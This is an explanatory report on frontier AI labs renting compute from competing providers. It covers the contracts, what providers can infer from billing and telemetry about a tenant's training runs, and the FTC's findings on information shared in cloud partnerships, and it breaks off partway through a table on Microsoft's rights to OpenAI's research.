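# When AI labs train on competitors' compute: confidentiality and race dynamics

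## Which AI labs rent computing power from competitors, and why?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rent most of the hardware they use, and several of the companies they rent it from sell competing AI models. Google builds Gemini and also hosts Claude. SpaceX, which has owned the Grok models since it merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, now leases data centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google. In *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, the commentator Alderson (2026) compared xAI to a property trust that also runs an AI lab.

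In these deals, one company (the provider) rents compute to an AI developer (the tenant). Compute is processing capacity, measured in chips, chip-hours or operations.

### Training, clusters and leases

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict how a text continues. Training sets the weights, and anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. The developer feeds the program a batch of text, measures how far off the predictions were, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes and starts on the next batch. For a frontier model, one near the limit of what AI can currently do, repeating these steps over trillions of words takes weeks or months. Later stages adjust the same weights using other material, such as worked examples or problems whose answers a computer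 can check.

No single chip could do this in a useful time. Developers use accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and connect many thousands of them into a cluster over a fast network. Each accelerator handles part of the batch or part of the model, and the accelerators exchange results at every step, so one slow chip can delay the rest. A cluster with different types of chip is therefore poorly suited to training. xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, mixes GPU types, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, this made it unsuitable for training Grok.

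Inference, also called serving, means running a finished model to answer users. A lab short of serving capacity can use almost any modern accelerators that have power and a network connection, because each copy of a model needs only a fairly small group of chips and the copies don't need to exchange results.

Renting takes several forms. In an ordinary cloud service, customers share a building and pay for machines by the hour, while the provider owns and runs the chips, network and cooling. Frontier labs usually reserve whole clusters for years. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana houses much of Anthropic's compute. The most extensive form is leasing an entire data centre. In May 2026 Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs, though SpaceX still owns the chips.

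A provider can also run a lab's model itself and sell access to it, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes that OpenAI shares in the revenue from this compute but has no operational control over it. Counting this compute might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%.

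### Who rents from whom

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented because the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and has to describe them in its registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), dated 26 October 2026. The newsletter article *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) examines the amended version of 2 November and finds that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, whether or not it uses the capacity.

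OpenAI has no public filing, but Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, reported that it had filed confidentially. The tracker behind AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts, counting "up to" amounts in full. The largest contract, about $300 billion, is with Oracle, which is excluded from the table below because it builds no frontier model. The same tracker lists $248 billion in Amazon contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion minimum leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI.

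On the SpaceX leases, *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, compares what the two companies told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Memphis Flyer reported the terms of Google's lease from an SEC filing. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) covers SpaceX's deal with a smaller tenant, Reflection, a startup that builds open-source models.

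The sizes in the table mix minimum payments, upper limits and chip counts, so the rows cannot be added together.

| Tenant | Provider (its own models) | Chips | Reported size | Date | Known use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft (MAI) | Mostly Nvidia GPUs | $250 billion | October 2025 | Split undisclosed | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | Google (Gemini) | Unspecified | Unspecified | 2025 | Undisclosed | Epoch AI |
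| OpenAI | Amazon (Nova) | Unspecified | About $138 billion, by subtraction | February 2026 | Undisclosed | AIStockWire, Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | Google (Gemini) | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion to 2033 | March 2026, since amended | Serving and research; training not itemised | Sean |
| Anthropic | Amazon (Nova) | Trainium | At least $110.0 billion to 2036 | April 2026 | Training and serving | Sean |
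| Anthropic | Microsoft (MAI) | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion to 2033 | November 2025 | Undisclosed | Sean |
| Anthropic | SpaceX (Grok) | Nvidia GPUs | About 325,000 GPUs in June, later enlarged; up to $120.5 billion | May 2026, since amended | Serving on Colossus 1; remainder undisclosed | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Google | SpaceX (Grok) | Nvidia GPUs | About 110,000 GPUs | June 2026 | Serving | Memphis Flyer |
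| Meta | Google (Gemini) | Unspecified | Unspecified | From late 2025 | Undisclosed | Epoch AI |
| Reflection | SpaceX (Grok) | Nvidia GB300 | $150 million a month to 2029 | June 2026 | Undisclosed | Axios |

The column on use has the least information, but it is important because a company that hosts training has a competitor's next model on its machines, rather than one the public can already use. The clearest case of training on a competitor's machines is Anthropic's arrangement with Amazon. When Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs, it called Amazon its "primary training partner and cloud provider". In the same announcement, Anthropic linked the Google chips to customer demand, testing and alignment research, but did not say which models would train on them.

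The SpaceX leases look more like overflow capacity for serving models. Techopedia quoted Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown on "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus". Google told The Next Web that its lease was "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for business customers. The filings on Anthropic's larger, amended lease list dollar amounts but not how the capacity will be used, so Anthropic could also train models there.

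Microsoft and Amazon are also harder to classify as rivals than Google is. Both build their own models, but Epoch AI says it knows little about the scale of those efforts.

### How much the labs use, and who owns it

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a standard GPU of 2023. Perhaps 16 million of these H100-equivalents were running, if a chip takes three months to go from delivery to operation. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work.

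OpenAI used about 1.7 million of these, or 10% to 15% of the operating total. This is the most reliable of these estimates because OpenAI had published the electrical capacity of its data centres. Anthropic probably had a little over 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together, the three labs accounted for 20% to 30% of the world's operating compute.

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, but much of that ran advertising and recommendation systems or, in Google's case, cloud customers' workloads. Epoch AI's first-pass guess is that the frontier labs inside the two companies used about half of what their parents owned, or some 15% of the world total. All five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller model developers, companies running openly available models, and non-language AI.

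OpenAI rents its compute, but it may have had as much available as Google's own lab, DeepMind. Epoch AI could not tell which had more. A lab can therefore reach the frontier without owning chips. But Google, the largest single owner of chips, is also a competitor, and a lab that needs to rent hundreds of thousands of them soon ends up discussing a deal with Google.

These shares have surely changed since. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total was growing threefold. In its deliberately naive illustration, two labs that together start with a fifth of the world's compute and keep growing at OpenAI's pace hold about 80% of it within five years.

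### Why a lab rents from a rival

AI labs rent computing power from competitors mainly because they are short of it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Demand for its Claude Code and Cowork products surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Before the Colossus lease, Alderson recounts, Anthropic was rationing subscribers' usage at peak hours. It lifted the restrictions once the new capacity arrived.

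Even with enough money, such a shortage takes time to fix, because a data centre needs land, permits, cooling and above all electricity. The consultancy IDC (2026) argues that these now come before model development in the competition between labs. Many data centre projects are running late, and GPU rental prices had risen about 30% by May 2026.

Labs rent heavily from providers that have no frontier model to promote, such as Oracle, CoreWeave and Lambda. But much of the capacity that independent firms offer does not exist yet, while a rival with a finished data centre can supply chips within a month. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments either depends on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance or a building, or can be terminated. One $34.9 billion commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda fails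 to secure its lease.

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that it costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. It intends to replace this capacity with Anthropic Direct, a programme of leased chips in dedicated facilities. It also uses several makes of chip so that it doesn't depend on any one supplier.

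The providers' reasons are more varied. SpaceX had unused chips, and its contracts with Anthropic and Google, as first signed, could bring in about $26 billion a year. Fortune (2026) calculated that this is more than the company's entire revenue in the previous year. Musk's public criticism of Claude, which IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports alongside the contract figures, did not prevent the Anthropic deal. Alderson conjectures that SpaceX had other motives too, including making its share sale more appealing to investors and putting pressure on OpenAI, with which Musk was in litigation. Alderson also infers that demand for Grok was weak, which would help explain the spare capacity.

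Google and Amazon earn money from renting computing power to Anthropic and also own part of the company. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the S-1, Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares under a March 2026 agreement and offered to invest up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion under an April agreement and offered up to $15 billion more, in instalments due as Anthropic reaches compute milestones under the two companies' commercial agreements. At the $965 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported in June, these holdings give both providers a strong interest in a competitor's success.

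Google and Amazon also design accelerators to compete with Nvidia's, and they need a large, demanding customer to show that a new chip works well. Project Rainier had around 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium2 at the end of 2025. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, presented Anthropic's order as a sign that Google's TPUs are good value for money. Neither company has put a figure on what its chip designers gain from having Anthropic as a customer, but they probably gain something.

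### Three different risks

In its S-1, Anthropic warns that suppliers who are also competitors may "prioritize their own compute needs" and may "gain insight" into its operations and compute requirements, which "could inform their competitive strategies" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies list risks in a prospectus whether or not they have occurred, so the passage is not evidence that any of this has happened. It also groups together supply and confidentiality risks, which are better considered separately.

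One risk of renting computing power from a competitor is losing secrets: the model's weights, training data, code, architecture (its components and how they connect) and the methods that make a training run succeed. A rival with these could copy the model or skip years of experiments. Google's contract with SpaceX provides that Google keeps ownership of its products, content and models, but that provision doesn't determine who can see them.

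A provider can probably learn about a rival's competitive position much more easily than about how its model works. It might know how many chips a tenant has ordered, when a large training run began, or that demand has jumped. These facts wouldn't show the provider how to build anything, but it could use them to decide when to release its own model, how much to spend, or whether to hurry.

A lab that rents computing power from a competitor depends on that competitor even if encryption hides every detail of its training runs. The provider could still deliver late, raise the price at renewal or take the machines back. SpaceX told the SEC that if its agreements with Anthropic ended, it could easily pass the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. After an initial period, either side may end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

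## What can a provider see of a training run?

A provider knows how much capacity a tenant has rented and can usually tell when the machines are busy. It doesn't normally see the tenant's code or data. Most of the uncertainty is about what a provider can learn from telemetry, the measurements it takes to keep its machines running, such as power draw and network traffic. Researchers have shown that telemetry can be used to distinguish training from other work fairly reliably. There is much less evidence that it reveals anything about a new model's design.

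### Five layers of information

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe what providers know about their customers in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They wanted providers to help enforce AI regulation, so they needed to find out which records already exist. They read the privacy policies of large and small providers and drew on six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The table divides the information into five layers, as they do. A node is a single computer in the cluster, often with several accelerators.

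| Layer | Examples | Do providers normally collect it? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Names, addresses, login times | Yes | Who the tenant is |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | How much computing the tenant could do, and when |
| Cluster telemetry | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | How busy the machines are and which ones work together |
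| Node telemetry | Chip utilisation, memory traffic | Some providers do | What kind of work is running, and roughly how much |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, training settings | No | The model's design and how the tenant trains it |

A provider learns little from customer details in these deals, because it has already negotiated in person with any company that rents 100,000 chips. Login times and network addresses might show which of the customer's offices use the cluster, though the customer can falsify much of this information.

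Billing data is more useful to a competitor, and the tenant can't hide it, because to send an invoice the provider has to know which chips it rented out and for how long.

Cluster telemetry is almost as hard to avoid, because a site has to stay within its electrical limits. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this at a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. The readings from the racks' own power supplies are too high, so Meta corrects them using sensors on the electrical panels, which measure the combined draw of several racks. When a piece of power equipment nears its limit, Meta lowers the power limit of every accelerator that equipment feeds, because slowing only a few chips would hold up the whole training job. Meta owns this cluster, but a provider needs similar readings to run a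 site this large for someone else.

Practice varies more for node telemetry. Heim and colleagues found that the tools exist and that some providers use them. The records can be detailed. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), researchers recorded each GPU's power, activity and communication every second on a large academic cluster, then matched the readings to the name and number of the running job. They mention that users may have privacy concerns. Heim and colleagues also warn that some of these measurements could expose details of a customer's data, even if the provider never opens a file.

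Operators have ordinary reasons to collect such readings. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) sorts jobs by whether arithmetic or memory access limits their speed, and measures how evenly each job spreads its work over its GPUs. The aim is to help users request the right number of GPUs and help operators decide where to place jobs. A competitor could use the same figures to gauge how well a lab uses its hardware.

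According to Heim and colleagues, providers don't look at a customer's code and data without permission, except to keep the cluster working or when the law compels them to. Internal rules and audits govern which employees may do so. Confidentiality therefore depends a good deal on the provider's conduct, unless the customer also uses hardware that encrypts data during computation.

### Scale

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many operations a customer has carried out. An operation is a single multiplication or addition. The simplest version multiplies four numbers:

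operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves. Suppose a tenant rents 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

For comparison, a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

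The provider knows the number of chips and days from its billing records and the peak speed from the chip's specifications, but it has to assume or measure the utilisation. In this example, the total falls to 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations at 30% utilisation and rises to 3.9 × 10²⁶ at 50%. Peak speed is also less definite than the specifications suggest, because chips run faster with less precise number formats. Heim and colleagues give an example in which about 60,000 Nvidia H100s need 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10²⁶ operations, whereas the formula gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ for a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. A competitor could rely on such an estimate for little more than the order of magnitude.

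A provider with node telemetry can replace the assumed utilisation with a measured one. Power readings are a poorer substitute. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power draw alone only weakly limits the possible amount of computation, because the energy cost of an operation varies with the number format and other choices. Ardestani and colleagues also found that performance doesn't change in proportion to power. Lowering a GB200's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts didn't change its memory speed, but lowering it to 800 watts reduced that speed by 15%.

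All this concerns the tenant's total computation, but a competitor would care more about the size of one particular run. The rented capacity gives only an upper bound on that. In the example, no run on the cluster could exceed 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, the most the chips could perform at full speed throughout. The tenant could use all of that capacity to train one model, train several smaller ones, or serve customers with a finished model. Some chips will also stand idle or repeat work after a failure. If 30% of the 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations went to experiments and serving, the main run used at most 2.2 × 10²⁶.

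Measured utilisation narrows the range, but the provider still can't know whether every operation belonged to the same run. The bound also covers only the provider's own machines, so a tenant that continues the run elsewhere can end up with a larger model than any single provider's records would suggest.

Even an exact count of operations wouldn't reveal the model's size. A lab can use 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a very large model on less data or a smaller model on more data. With better methods, it could also get a better model than its rival from the same number of operations. The provider learns roughly how much the tenant can afford to invest in its next model.

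### Timing

A provider gets its earliest information from reservations, since it has to know in advance when to hand over the chips. A reservation for a large new block of accelerators with a fast network between them suggests that a lab is planning a large training run, but it doesn't show when the run will begin. The lab may first test the hardware or run small experiments, or it may have booked early because chips are scarce. Frontier labs also often reserve clusters for years, so the start of a reservation may have no connection with any particular model.

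Changes in load are more informative. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a heavy, fairly steady load that keeps thousands of accelerators near their rated power for several days to several months. Occasionally much of the cluster goes idle, and within seconds the site's power falls to 20% or 25% of its maximum, then recovers just as fast. The load from serving a model instead varies with user activity.

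Training also has a much faster rhythm. At each step the accelerators calculate together and then pause to exchange results. During these pauses, according to *EasyRider* (2026), the power draw of an Nvidia H100 can fall by 80% almost instantly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that this rhythm, which repeats about once a second, was still visible in the power draw of a whole data centre. When the operator did not try to hide anything, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of power data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

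This result has two important limits. The researchers had no measurements from a real site, so they generated the data from a mathematical model, and they invented the part that represents serving. Their method detects a repeating schedule, which work other than training can also produce. For example, running a finished model through a long list of test questions might look similar.

Measurements closer to the chip give comparable accuracy on real hardware. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs provide as standard, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, with workloads that included image recognition, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and the training of language models with up to 70 billion weights. Their classifier,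 a program that learns from labelled examples, was 98.2% accurate at identifying whether a GPU was training a model.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data.

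Both experiments were far smaller than a frontier cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used nodes with up to eight GPUs, and Gargiulo and Kulp used a single GPU. But a larger cluster may not hide training any better. Kimpson and colleagues measured a single GPU and found that the rhythm of its training was faint, because it had no other chips to wait for. In a large cluster, thousands of chips pause together. A bigger reason for doubt is that all these studies used Nvidia hardware, and none tested Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, which Anthropic also rents.

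The signal may also get weaker as data centres smooth out their power use. Sudden swings can destabilise the electricity grid, so engineers are looking for ways to remove them. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply that turns an abrupt drop into a gradual one lasting tens of seconds. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) proposes running inference work during the dips that occur when a training run saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can restart after a failure. Both methods would make a run harder to recognise from outside the site. But the provider may well have sensors behind the smoothing equipment, where the swings remain.

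A provider can probably tell that a large run started in, say, January and that the load ended in April, but it is much harder to tell what this means. The run might have finished, failed or moved to another cluster, or the lab might have stopped it because the results were disappointing. A long run at full power might also be a large experiment that never becomes a product. Even if the main run succeeds, the lab still has to do the later stages of training and test the model, so the end of the load doesn't show when the model will be released.

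### Architecture

The best-known evidence that telemetry can reveal a model's architecture comes from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released records of 3,430 jobs that trained neural networks of ten known types (26 classes, counting variants), and invited others to identify the network from the telemetry. Four of the types process images, two process language and four process graphs, which are networks of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. The best of the researchers' initial methods reached 93% accuracy.

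In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), Weiss, McDonald and colleagues then raised the accuracy above 95% using seven readings from each GPU, which covered utilisation, memory, temperature and power. These readings contain none of the tenant's code or data, so the result shows that different networks leave different traces in ordinary telemetry.

The 95% accuracy in identifying a model's architecture may not carry over to frontier models. Heim and colleagues point out that researchers mostly created the labelled data in such studies by running the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and datasets than real customers use. The studies also covered few hardware configurations. The labelled jobs at MIT ran on machines with two Nvidia V100 GPUs each, a chip from 2017, whereas a frontier run uses tens of thousands of much newer accelerators.

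The figure may also overstate how well the classifier works. About 42% of the labelled jobs used one type of network, U-Net, while the four graph networks together made up less than 4%, so a classifier can reach a high overall score and still do badly on the rare types. Many jobs used several GPUs, each of which produced its own record. Weiss and colleagues split 19,481 of these records into training and test sets but don't mention keeping records from the same job together. If records from one job ended up in both sets, the test was easier than identifying a job the classifier had never encountered.

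The main difficulty is that recognising a known model family is far from recovering a new design. The MIT classifiers chose from a list of networks for which they had labelled examples. A new architecture isn't on the list, so a classifier of this kind would label it as whichever known network left the most similar trace. Even a correct label might be nearly worthless to a competitor, because almost all large language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers published in 2017. A competitor would want to know how many layers the model has, how large they are, what data the lab chose, and which settings kept the run stable. These facts are in the code and data, and the MIT studies didn't try to infer them.

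More recent work on telemetry mostly addresses a simpler question. Rahman and Tajdari, like Gargiulo and Kulp, set out to distinguish training from other workloads, because a regulator would need to know that. Their higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that classifiers are getting better at identifying architectures.

Specialised equipment can extract more information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite published attacks that recovered the architectures and weights of neural networks from physical signals such as magnetic fields. These attacks go well beyond routine monitoring, and success against a network on one device doesn't establish that they would work on a training run spread over a whole cluster. But a provider has the tenant's chips in its own building, while an outside attacker would first have to get near them.

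### Reinforcement learning and several sites

The studies of workload classification mostly assume that training looks different from inference, but reinforcement learning reduces the difference. In this later stage of training, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the lab adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts, called rollouts, is itself inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) explains that labs often use the same software for rollouts as for serving customers.

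Serving customers and generating rollouts still differ in ways that could affect the load. Customers' requests arrive whenever customers send them, while the training program has a whole batch of problems ready at the start of each round. In synchronous reinforcement learning, the program must wait for enough rollouts to finish before it can update the weights, so a few long answers can hold up everything else. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, rollouts continue during the update but use slightly outdated weights.

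A provider might be able to recognise these patterns, but the new classification studies offer little evidence either way. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of training, none of which was reinforcement learning, and Rahman and Tajdari don't list it among their ordinary training runs. Kimpson and colleagues exclude training that doesn't proceed in regular, synchronised steps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge. A provider that relied on telemetry could therefore notice the end of the long first stage of training and then mistake months of reinforcement learning for ordinary inference.

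If a run is spread over several sites that all belong to one provider, Heim and colleagues consider it fairly easy to detect, because the provider can combine its records. If the sites belong to different providers, each has records of only its own part. A provider also measures the data that enters and leaves its cluster, so it might notice steady traffic with machines elsewhere, but it wouldn't know how many chips were at the other end or what they were doing.

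Providers could in principle pool their records. Heim and colleagues suggest a secure way to do this for regulators, but note that sharing details of customers' training runs is commercially sensitive and might raise antitrust problems. Competing providers would have even less reason to help one another estimate a tenant's progress.

Anthropic already rents from four competitors, so none of them can work out Anthropic's total computing from its own records. Splitting the work hides less if each provider has a distinct job, because a company that hosts most of a lab's training learns about the next model even if another company serves it to users. Dividing a single run between providers would conceal more, but a slow link between sites would delay every step of a conventional run.

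### Shared clouds and leased buildings

How much telemetry a provider has depends heavily on who runs the software. In a typical shared cloud, the provider uses a hypervisor, its own software running beneath the tenant's operating system, to divide servers into virtual machines that behave like separate computers. The hypervisor gives the provider a convenient place to collect node telemetry. The provider may also run the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, which gives it a list of jobs with their start times and sometimes their names.

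A tenant that wants more control can rent "bare metal" servers, on which it installs and runs all the software itself. Heim and colleagues note that it is then difficult for the provider to collect data on chip utilisation and from the chips' internal counters. The provider still controls the network and measures power. It therefore loses much of the fourth layer in the table but keeps most of the first three.

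If a tenant leases an entire building and also operates the network and the scheduler, the provider may see only the contract, the electricity use and the cooling. Those are enough to estimate the scale of the work and to notice when the load changes. Electricity use is easier to interpret here than at a shared site, because the main meter records only one customer's use.

SpaceX and Anthropic have this kind of lease at Colossus 1, but what SpaceX can measure there depends on how the two companies divide the running of the site. If Anthropic manages the servers itself, SpaceX probably has less detailed information about them than Amazon could collect on machines it operates for Anthropic. Anthropic is known to serve finished models from Colossus 1 and to train on Amazon's machines, so training, the more sensitive work, may run where the provider can see more.

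## What do tenants disclose by agreement, and how is it used?

AI labs have agreed to give their providers far more than telemetry could reveal, including training methods, unreleased models and forecasts of their computing needs. Most of the public evidence comes from a US government study of three partnerships and from Microsoft and OpenAI's announcements about their contract. Providers have used such information to plan data centres and improve their chips, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of a lab's models. The contracts seem to permit most of this. The evidence includes no case of a provider misusing telemetry from a training run, but nobody collected the evidence to look for such misuse.

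### The Federal Trade Commission's study

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet (Google's parent company) to hand over documents about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without pursuing a particular case. It asked for the agreements, analyses of their effect on competition, and senior managers' documents from January 2022 onward on subjects such as exclusivity and privileged access. The companies supplied material until September 2024.

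The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the separate partnerships that Amazon and Google have with Anthropic. Staff could quote documents that the companies wrote for their own managers, which are often franker than press releases. But they had to protect trade secrets, so they blacked out names and figures and combined findings from different companies. Findings typically refer to "at least one" provider, so readers usually can't tell which of the three it was, or whether two remarks came from the same company.

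Staff expressly declined to judge how the partnerships affect competition, which would have required evidence from companies outside the study and a broader market analysis. They also did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Their report is therefore good evidence of what information passed between the companies, and sometimes of how a provider hoped to use it, but it can't show how much the information helped.

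These deals included investment as well as rented computing. According to public figures staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The labs also received discounts on computing, some much larger than certain advertised discounts. Staff couldn't tell whether a lab could have got the money and computing without accepting the other terms, so the labs may have had little choice about what they shared. A tenant that only leases machines, as Google does from SpaceX, has less reason to disclose anything. Staff warn that their findings may not apply to other partnerships.

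### What the labs shared

At least two of the three partnerships gave a provider access to some of a lab's core technology. FTC staff mention the specifications of leading models, the methods used to develop them, and the procedures for testing and deploying them. Early in one partnership, the provider said the companies might share "pretraining algorithmic insights", among other things. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, and such an insight might let a lab train an equally good model with less computation.

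Providers wanted this knowledge for different reasons. One called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. According to another passage quoted by FTC staff, working with a lab would help the provider "learn the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models". At least one provider saw its partnership as an alternative to developing models in-house, and its executives agreed that paying for both made little sense. The companies recognized the risk to the labs. One of the five wrote about providers "cloning" their partners' research, and one provider noted that its partner still felt threatened by it as a competitor.

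Much of the knowledge that makes a training run succeed is never written into a specification, but engineers who work together can share it. Under at least one partnership, employees could join a team at the other company, develop products with it and spend most of their time there. One company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology and intellectual property. Another document records interest in having senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner on model training and new architectures. This arrangement also helped the labs, because a provider's engineers could help with problems such as server failures, but engineers who return to a competitor still know which experiments failed.

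At least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. It thought the data could "accelerate our development efforts". Training a new model to imitate a stronger model's answers is cheaper than paying people to write examples of similar quality. Of the practices staff describe, this is the most direct use of a lab's work to build a competing product. Staff discuss it under what the partnerships permit and don't call it a breach, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking what the contract allowed. In at least one partnership, the lab also sought training data from the provider's products and services.

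Joint chip design requires a lab to explain which calculations its models depend on and where existing hardware slows them down. Anthropic has said publicly that it works closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design company, on future Trainium chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had helped Microsoft refine its Maia chip and test it with OpenAI's models. One company in the study estimated that joint design had improved the provider's price-performance, the amount of computing a customer gets for its money, though the study doesn't give a figure. At least one provider also wanted to make sure a major lab wasn't training only on a competitor's chips. A lab gets better hardware from this work, but if it asks for a chip suited to its next architecture, the designers learn something about that architecture.

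At least one provider could also see how many customers bought model access directly from a lab, and how the lab's revenue changed from week to week. At least one contract required the lab to supply financial and performance data, which one of the companies called "very sensitive".

A provider can learn about a lab's customers even without such a clause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run platforms on which businesses choose among models from many developers, including the provider's own. At least one provider compares customers' use of its own models with their use of other developers' models, and uses the results in business decisions. This also exposes developers outside the three partnerships. Microsoft reported in 2024 that its Azure catalogue offered nearly 1,700 models.

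A data centre takes years to build, so a lab has to discuss its future needs long before it places an order. In the summary of their study, FTC staff quote one provider telling its managers that its partnership was a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". The provider expected this knowledge to improve its chips, networks and data centres and help it win against a competitor whose name staff removed. That competitor may well have been another cloud company. But the provider could also use the lab's forecasts to estimate how large a training run the lab hopes to attempt in a few years, which it can't do from billing records.

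Agreements can also reveal when a lab will release a model, which is very hard to infer from telemetry. Under at least one partnership, the lab effectively couldn't launch a new model on its own service before launching it on the provider's cloud, so the provider presumably needed some warning. At least one partnership also gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and a spokesperson said Microsoft would keep receiving information from OpenAI after giving up the seat.

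### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research

Microsoft and OpenAI have published unusually detailed terms for sharing research. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's commercial rights were to end when OpenAI reached AGI, so the companies needed a way to decide when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows their attempts. Under a 2023 agreement reported by The Information, OpenAI would count as having reached AGI once its systems could earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

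Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". The published terms have changed considerably since then.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive licence, ending at AGI | Licence through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 |
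| OpenAI's research methods and internal models | Terms unpublished | Rights until a panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI | Barred without OpenAI | Allowed | Not mentioned |

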